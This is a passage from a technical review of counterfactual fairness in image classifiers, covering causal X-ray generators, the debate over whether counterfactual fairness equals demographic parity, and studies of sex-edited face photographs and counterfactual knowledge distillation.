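*Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* reports a similar benefit from pretraining on over 565,000 demographically balanced synthetic X-rays. The pretrained classifiers were more accurate and fairer on more than 137,000 real X-rays from five institutions. This is stronger evidence that balanced synthetic images can help without causal modelling, but it doesn't show whether a causal graph would have helped more.

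### RadCF and the direction of the X-ray beam

For a downstream test of RadCF, the causal X-ray generator, Xing and colleagues created training sets in which the view predicted effusion. At the strongest bias, 81% of the patients imaged from back to front had effusion, compared with 0.6% of those imaged from front to back. At the weakest, the figures were 17.9% and 9.9%.

To test whether the classifiers relied on the view, they changed it in test images and measured how often the diagnosis changed. This rate rose from 11% at the weakest bias to 47% at the strongest. Flipping the image, shifting it slightly or adjusting its brightness didn't produce the same increase, so the classifiers weren't just becoming more sensitive to any change in the image.

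They then tried to reduce this reliance by adding images with the view changed. For comparison, they repeated images with rare combinations of view and disease or applied ordinary changes such as cropping and rotation. The table shows the results at the strongest bias, for a separate set of classifiers.

| Training method | AUC, real images | AUC, changed view | Diagnoses that changed | AUC gap between views |
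|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.703 | 0.531 | 59.3% | 0.084 |
| Repeating rare combinations | 0.734 | 0.581 | 46.8% | 0.030 |
| Ordinary augmentation | 0.714 | 0.528 | 65.5% | 0.036 |
| Counterfactual augmentation | 0.712 | 0.683 | 11.5% | 0.071 |

Counterfactual augmentation greatly reduced the number of diagnoses that changed with the view. But it barely improved the AUC on real images, and repeating rare combinations gave both a higher AUC and a smaller gap between views. Counterfactual augmentation showed a clear advantage only on generated images.

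Xing and colleagues used different versions of RadCF to create the training images and the test images, so that a classifier would not score higher just for learning the peculiarities of one generator. This is a better design than using one generator for both, though two versions of RadCF may still share some errors.

This experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the causal graph, because it didn't compare RadCF with a non-causal generator. In the graph, the view affects only the image, so the fixed and causal methods would give the generator the same attributes. The results depend on how well RadCF changes the view, not on the arrows between the other attributes.

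Effusion affects the view, so the causal graph matters when effusion is changed. But Xing and colleagues compared only the quality of images generated with and without following the arrow from effusion to view. They did not train classifiers on those images.

In *Counterfactual Marginalisation*, Ibrahim, Warr and colleagues (2026) tested a causal generator on classifiers with known bias. They generated 16 versions of each test patient, covering both sexes and eight ages. They then added a fixed amount to an ordinary effusion classifier's score for every woman. This bias doesn't change the ranking of patients within each sex, so separate AUCs for women and men cannot reveal it.

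As the added amount rose from 0 to 0.5, 1 and 2, the average loss over the generated versions rose from 0.594 to 0.724, 0.771 and 0.919. The loss on real images stayed near 0.44 at added amounts up to 1 and rose to 0.502 at 2, so the generated images revealed the bias at smaller added amounts. However, the study used only one causal graph and left sensitivity to the choice of graph for future work.

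## Whether counterfactually fair image classifiers treat groups equally

A classifier can give each patient the same diagnosis it would give if their sex were different, yet still miss the disease more often in one sex than in the other. Theorists disagree about when this can happen. If counterfactual fairness always coincided with some measure of group fairness, auditors could check it by comparing rates between groups, without generated images.

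### The claim that it is demographic parity

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that the two criteria are nearly equivalent. They assume that the noise U is independent of the sensitive attribute A. Averaging the definition of counterfactual fairness over everyone in group a gives

P(Ŷ(a)=y | A=a) = P(Ŷ(a′)=y | A=a)

The left side is the rate of prediction y in group a. On the right, Ŷ(a′) depends only on U, which has the same distribution in both groups, so the right side equals the rate in group a′. The two rates are therefore equal, so the classifier satisfies demographic parity.

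To show the converse, that parity implies counterfactual fairness, Rosenblatt and Witter take any predictor that satisfies parity, define its output as the latent variable u, and define a new predictor that outputs u. Parity makes u independent of A, and changing A does not change u, so the new predictor is counterfactually fair. They accept that this can fail if the causal model is already fixed, since their result lets the modeller build a causal model around the predictor.

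Silva (2024), who co-wrote the original definition, replied in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* that calling a prediction a latent variable does not make it a cause of anyone's features. His counterexample works like the earlier heart-width classifier. Its scores have the same distribution in men and women, so parity holds, but it is counterfactually fair in Model 1 and not in Model 2.

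Silva's version also covers the cases between those two models. Let X₀ and X₁ be the measurements one person would have in each group, normally distributed with correlation ρ. The predictor's score is the person's measurement minus their group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. A person who scores 1 would score ρ on average in the other group, with variance 1 − ρ², so the predictor is counterfactually fair only if ρ = 1. Nobody observes both measurements of the same person, so no data can determine ρ.

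Silva accepts that counterfactual fairness implies parity when the predictor uses only noise that is independent of A. The implication fails if the predictor also uses a feature that correlates with A but isn't affected by it, such as age in the earlier example. In the appendix to their original paper, Kusner and colleagues had stated that parity follows in a narrow case, when A and X determine the noise exactly and any observed inputs are independent of A once the noise is known.

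Even where counterfactual fairness implies parity, the resulting conclusion may be unwelcome. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves that without confounding, a counterfactually fair admissions process at Berkeley would satisfy parity. The overall gap in admission rates would then be evidence of unfairness, although the gap disappears within departments.

Parity can also hold for bad reasons. *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a university could satisfy it by admitting only those women who had faced few barriers. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) still relies on the supposed equivalence between parity and counterfactual fairness to dismiss counterfactual fairness.

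### Which causal graph matches which group measure

Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, show that which group measure counterfactual fairness matches depends on how A and the label came to be associated. Besides demographic parity and equalised odds, they consider calibration, which requires that, among people with the same prediction, the true label is positive equally often in every group.

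| Source of the association | Example | Matching measure |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the label | Race affects whether police record a crime, but not whether someone commits it | Demographic parity |
| Selection by label and group | Illness and social class both affect who has laboratory tests | Equalised odds |
| Selection by features and group | Financial records and group both affect who uses a bank | Calibration |

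The skewed CheXpert samples resemble the laboratory example, because the researchers selected patients by sex and diagnosis. Suppose such a sample has 1,000 women, 800 of them ill, and 1,000 men, 200 of them ill. Suppose also that a classifier that ignores sex detects 90% of the ill patients and wrongly flags 20% of the healthy ones. It flags 760 women and 340 men, so it fails parity. It also fails calibration, since 95% of the flagged women are ill but only 53% of the flagged men are. But it satisfies equalised odds, because its error rates are the same for both sexes.

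Anthis and Veitch simulated all three situations with census data. The counterfactually fair predictor's gap on the matching measure was at most 0.004, while its gaps on the other two measures ranged from 0.08 to 0.82. When the data were selected by label, it was slightly less accurate than an ordinary predictor on the biased data (86.1% against 87.7%) but more accurate on the unbiased data (86.6% against 85.7%).

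Their theorem makes two demanding assumptions. One is that nothing in the model is a common cause of A and the other variables. The other is faithfulness, which means that no two causal effects cancel exactly. Silva's predictor violates faithfulness by design, since subtracting the group mean cancels the effect of A on the average. Any method that trains a classifier to satisfy a group measure may produce the same kind of cancellation, so inferring counterfactual fairness from a good group score is risky.

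For equalised odds to match counterfactual fairness, every open path between the protected attribute A and the features that a fair classifier may use must run through the label. This is plausible for tabular data in which sex and disease are linked only through selection. It is less plausible for photographs, which contain many other features that correlate with sex.

### Edited faces from CelebA and LFW

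Jung, Yu and colleagues tested this on photographs of faces in *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (presented at NeurIPS 2024 and posted as a preprint in July 2026). The classifiers had to recognise blond hair in the CelebA dataset and smiles in Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), with sex as the sensitive attribute.

To make the test pairs, the researchers used InstructPix2Pix, a diffusion model that edits images from written instructions, with the prompts "turn the woman into a man" and "turn the man into a woman". They edited 720 CelebA photographs and 632 from LFW, balanced by sex and label. Five people judged each pair as correct or incorrect, and the researchers discarded pairs with two or fewer "correct" votes. This left only 230 CelebA pairs and 144 LFW pairs.

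The judges' guidelines listed nine features related to sex, including facial hair, jawline and hairline. Jung and colleagues did not consider make-up a sex characteristic, but they added it because the editor tended to remove it from women's faces and the judges would otherwise have rejected many pairs for that alone.

Five other people checked the surviving pairs. They judged by majority vote that the sex had changed correctly in 96.5% of the CelebA pairs and 98.6% of the LFW pairs. On average, blond hair, grey hair and smiling stayed the same in 96.0% of the CelebA pairs and 93.8% of the LFW pairs. They did not check hair length, which is central to explaining the results.

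The filtering also created an imbalance between the sexes in CelebA. The judges rejected 80% of edits that started from a man but only 57% of those that started from a woman, so about two thirds of the remaining pairs started from a woman. In LFW, the rejection rates were nearly equal.

Jung and colleagues used two measures. Counterfactual disparity is the share of edited pairs for which the predicted label changes. The equalised-odds gap is

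max |P(Ŷ=y′ | A=0, Y=y) − P(Ŷ=y′ | A=1, Y=y)|

taken over all true labels y and predictions y′, and expressed here in percentage points. For example, the gap would be 47 if a classifier recognised blond hair in 90% of blond women but only 43% of blond men. Because it takes the largest difference, a small group can determine it, and CelebA contains few blond men. They calculated this gap on the original test photographs, not on the edited ones.

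### Fewer changed predictions, but no smaller gap

They trained some classifiers normally, some with counterfactual augmentation, and some with a pair penalty. The table shows averages over four training runs, and for the gap it also shows the standard deviation between runs.

| Training method | CelebA, changed predictions | CelebA, gap | LFW, changed predictions | LFW, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
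| Ordinary | 10.26% | 47.10 ± 5.57 | 18.06% | 7.66 ± 0.49 |
| Augmentation | 4.65% | 44.71 ± 2.57 | 12.15% | 7.86 ± 1.70 |
| Pair penalty | 2.53% | 51.01 ± 1.71 | 9.20% | 8.74 ± 1.43 |

On CelebA, the pair penalty cut the number of pairs with changed predictions from about 24 of the 230 to about 6, but the equalised-odds gap rose from 47.10 to 51.01. That rise is smaller than the variation between ordinary training runs, so the penalty may not have caused it. The results still show that a classifier can come close to counterfactual fairness on these pairs without any visible improvement in equalised odds.

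As in the ImageCFGen study, the improvement on edited pairs may be somewhat overstated, because InstructPix2Pix also made the training edits, using the same prompts with different strength settings. Nobody filtered the training edits either, and if they were as unreliable as the test edits, most would have failed the human check.

### The hair-length theorem

Jung and colleagues explain the result with a third attribute, G, such as hair length, which correlates with sex but isn't caused by it. In a table of records, sex usually means something fixed before the other entries, but they argue that in a photograph it means visible traits such as a beard or an Adam's apple, which don't cause long or short hair. A correct counterfactual therefore leaves hair length unchanged, so a counterfactually fair classifier can use hair length.

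Their theorem divides an image into parts that show the label (X_Y), sex (X_A) and hair length (X_G). For a counterfactually fair classifier, the gap for a given true label y and prediction y′ is at most

Σ P(X_Y | Y=y) · max |P(Ŷ=y′ | X_Y, X_G) − P(Ŷ=y′ | X_Y, X_G′)|

where the sum runs over X_Y and the maximum over all pairs of hair lengths. In words, the gap cannot exceed the largest effect that hair length has on the prediction, averaged over the ways the label can look.

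The proof starts from the fact that the classifier's predictions depend only on X_Y and X_G. Among people with the same true label, X_Y has the same distribution in both sexes, so only differences in hair length can produce a gap. One can then match the men's hair lengths with the women's in any way that preserves both distributions. The average difference between the matched predictions cannot exceed the largest possible difference.

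Suppose a classifier recognises blond hair with probability 0.9 when it is long and 0.5 when it is short, regardless of the person's sex. Suppose 80% of blond women and 20% of blond men have long hair. The classifier then recognises 82% of the blond women and 58% of the blond men, a gap of 24 points. The theorem's limit is 40 points, which the classifier would reach only if all the blond women had long hair and all the blond men had short hair. The counterfactual disparity is still zero, because changing a person's sex while keeping their hair the same never changes the prediction.

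The bound shows that a large gap is possible, but not that the pair penalty makes a classifier rely more on hair length. Jung and colleagues suggest that it does, because networks that cannot use one easy cue tend to use another. For example, suppose a training set has equal numbers of women and men, 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond, and hair length is unrelated to hair colour within each sex. A classifier that can use sex gains nothing from hair length. But if the shares of long hair are the same as before, 19.6% of long-haired people and 6.4% of short-haired people are blond, so hair length becomes useful once the penalty rules out sex.

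The proof also assumes that how a given hair colour appears in the image does not depend on hair length. This is doubtful for blond hair, since long hair fills more of the image with colour.

### Testing reliance on hair

To measure the reliance on hair, Jung and colleagues chose 160 of the original CelebA photographs, 40 for each combination of sex and label. They painted rough strokes on them by hand, using the hair colour to add hair or the background colour to remove it. They then used SDEdit, a diffusion-based editor, to turn the strokes into realistic images.

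Altering hair length changed 15.27% of the ordinary classifier's predictions and 20.37% of the pair-penalty classifier's. This fits their explanation, though the difference is only about eight photographs. Some changed predictions may also be reasonable, because cutting off blond hair removes evidence that the person is blond.

The researchers also ran a synthetic test with small photographs of animals and vehicles, in which random noise stood in for sex and a change in contrast stood in for hair length. They varied how often the two occurred together. As the association grew stronger, the noise still did not affect the predictions of the classifier with the pair penalty, but its equalised-odds gap grew. Once the two cues matched more than about 70% of the time, this classifier relied on contrast more than the ordinary one did. This test supports the general mechanism better than the hair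 test does, because the researchers could change each cue exactly.

### Counterfactual knowledge distillation

If reliance on hair causes the gap, a classifier needs to ignore sex without relying more on hair. Jung and colleagues propose counterfactual knowledge distillation (CKD) for this, which trains a new "student" network to imitate an existing "teacher" in three steps.

1. Run the teacher on a photograph x and its edited version x′, and average the two internal codes: t = ½[f_T(x) + f_T(x′)].
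2. Train the student to give both images that same code, by penalising ½(‖f(x) − t‖² + ‖f(x′) − t‖²).
3. Add the ordinary classification loss and, optionally, the pair penalty.

Unlike the averaging method of Zhou and colleagues, CKD needs counterfactuals only during training, not for each new photograph.

The teacher should not depend much on hair length, so Jung and colleagues used an ordinary classifier, which had done better on the hair test than the classifier with the pair penalty. The table compares CKD with other methods on CelebA. Reweighting gives rare combinations of sex and label more influence in training. MFD, an earlier distillation method, makes the internal codes of men as a group similar to those of women as a group.

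| Training method | Accuracy | Changed predictions | Equalised-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.53% | 10.26% | 47.10 |
| Pair penalty | 94.10% | 2.53% | 51.01 |
| Reweighting | 95.16% | 5.50% | 24.21 |
| MFD | 94.37% | 4.61% | 19.00 |
| MFD with augmentation | 93.78% | 3.87% | 14.36 |
| CKD | 93.08% | 4.44% | 13.23 |

CKD had the smallest gap, and changing the hair length altered only 10.85% of its predictions. But its accuracy was 2.45 percentage points below that of ordinary training. MFD with augmentation did almost as well on the gap and slightly better on the other two measures. Its gap varied by 4.39 points between runs, so the ranking of the two methods is uncertain. Reweighting, without using any edited images, roughly halved both the changed predictions and the gap with little loss of accuracy.

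The choice of teacher matters a great deal. CKD's gap on CelebA was 34.49 when the teacher was a classifier trained with the pair penalty. Leaving out the optional pair penalty in the third step gave a CelebA gap of 14.11, close to the gap with the penalty included, so most of the benefit came from imitating the averaged codes.

In the synthetic test, CKD also kept a smaller gap than ordinary training when many of the training counterfactuals were faulty. Jung and colleagues replaced up to 60% of the counterfactuals with faulty ones. In half of these, almost nothing had changed, and in the other half the true label had changed along with the sensitive attribute. The gap rose from 7.30 to 14.94, compared with 27.46 for ordinary training.

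### What counts as part of sex

The theorem depends on treating hair length as separate from sex. If we instead treat it as an effect of sex, a correct counterfactual should change the hair too, so the edited pairs would be the wrong test of counterfactual fairness. A classifier that relies on hair length would then no longer be counterfactually fair.

This line is hard to draw. Make-up, for example, is a matter of convention like hair length, but the guidelines accept pairs in which make-up changes. The pair penalty therefore discourages the classifier from using make-up but not from using hair length. A different editor, or different instructions to the judges, might have reversed this. InstructPix2Pix has no causal graph specifying what should change with sex, so what changed in the accepted pairs depended on its training data and the human filtering.

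The edited faces cover only one attribute with two values. Jung and colleagues show examples of edits to age and skin colour but did not build test sets for them. Chest X-rays may have equivalents of hair length, such as scanner type if hospitals with different scanners see different proportions of men and women.

### Extensions since 2025

Later studies extend parts of this work without repeating its main comparison. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) edits the faces in real photographs to represent ten combinations of race and gender, leaving the clothing and background unchanged. It then tests vision-language models by asking them questions about the images, including questions about the person's salary and education. A masculine face on a feminine body might distort the answers, but the gender differences pointed the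 same way among images whose edited gender matched the original. The study does not show whether models with small counterfactual differences also have equal error rates across groups.

Editing quality may be less uneven with newer editors. *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing* (2026) compared how well models followed 17 instructions about facial hair on men's and women's faces. Three models showed gender bias on CelebA, but the models overall showed no clear tendency to edit men's faces better.

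*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) offers a theory of what happens when a classifier learns to ignore only some misleading cues. It builds on *A Whac-a-Mole Dilemma* (2023), which raised the problem that suppressing one cue can increase reliance on others. In Alavi's simplified model, a classifier adds up the evidence from each cue. Suppose a blond woman with short hair gets 1 point towards "blond" for her hair colour and 1.5 for being female, but loses 2 for her short hair. Her total is 0.5, so the classifier correctly labels her blond. If it ignores sex, her total falls to −1 and the label is wrong.

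This loss of support cannot by itself widen the gap between the sexes. Ignoring sex also removes the 1.5 points that counted against blond men, so it can only narrow the gap. The gap widens only if hair length gains influence. Alavi's model does not include this effect because it assumes that the misleading cues are independent among people with the same label, whereas hair length and sex are correlated.

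Alavi also tested the theory on photographs of birds in which both the background and a watermark were misleading. Training the classifier to ignore the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading, but raised accuracy in the worst group from 66.5% to 93.4%. Faulty edits did more damage when training included a penalty for inconsistent predictions on paired images, so applying it to unfiltered edits is risky. When 10% of the edits showed the wrong kind of bird, accuracy in the worst group was 85.9% with the penalty and 96.9% without it.

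Automatically generated edits did not improve worst-group accuracy on the CelebA blond-hair task, which was 42.8% with the edits and 43.5% for the same procedure without them. In one of three runs, an automatic check rejected the edit that changed gender, and in the other two it rejected every edit. Two methods that used the recorded sex labels instead of edited images reached worst-group accuracies of 87.6% and 89.9%.
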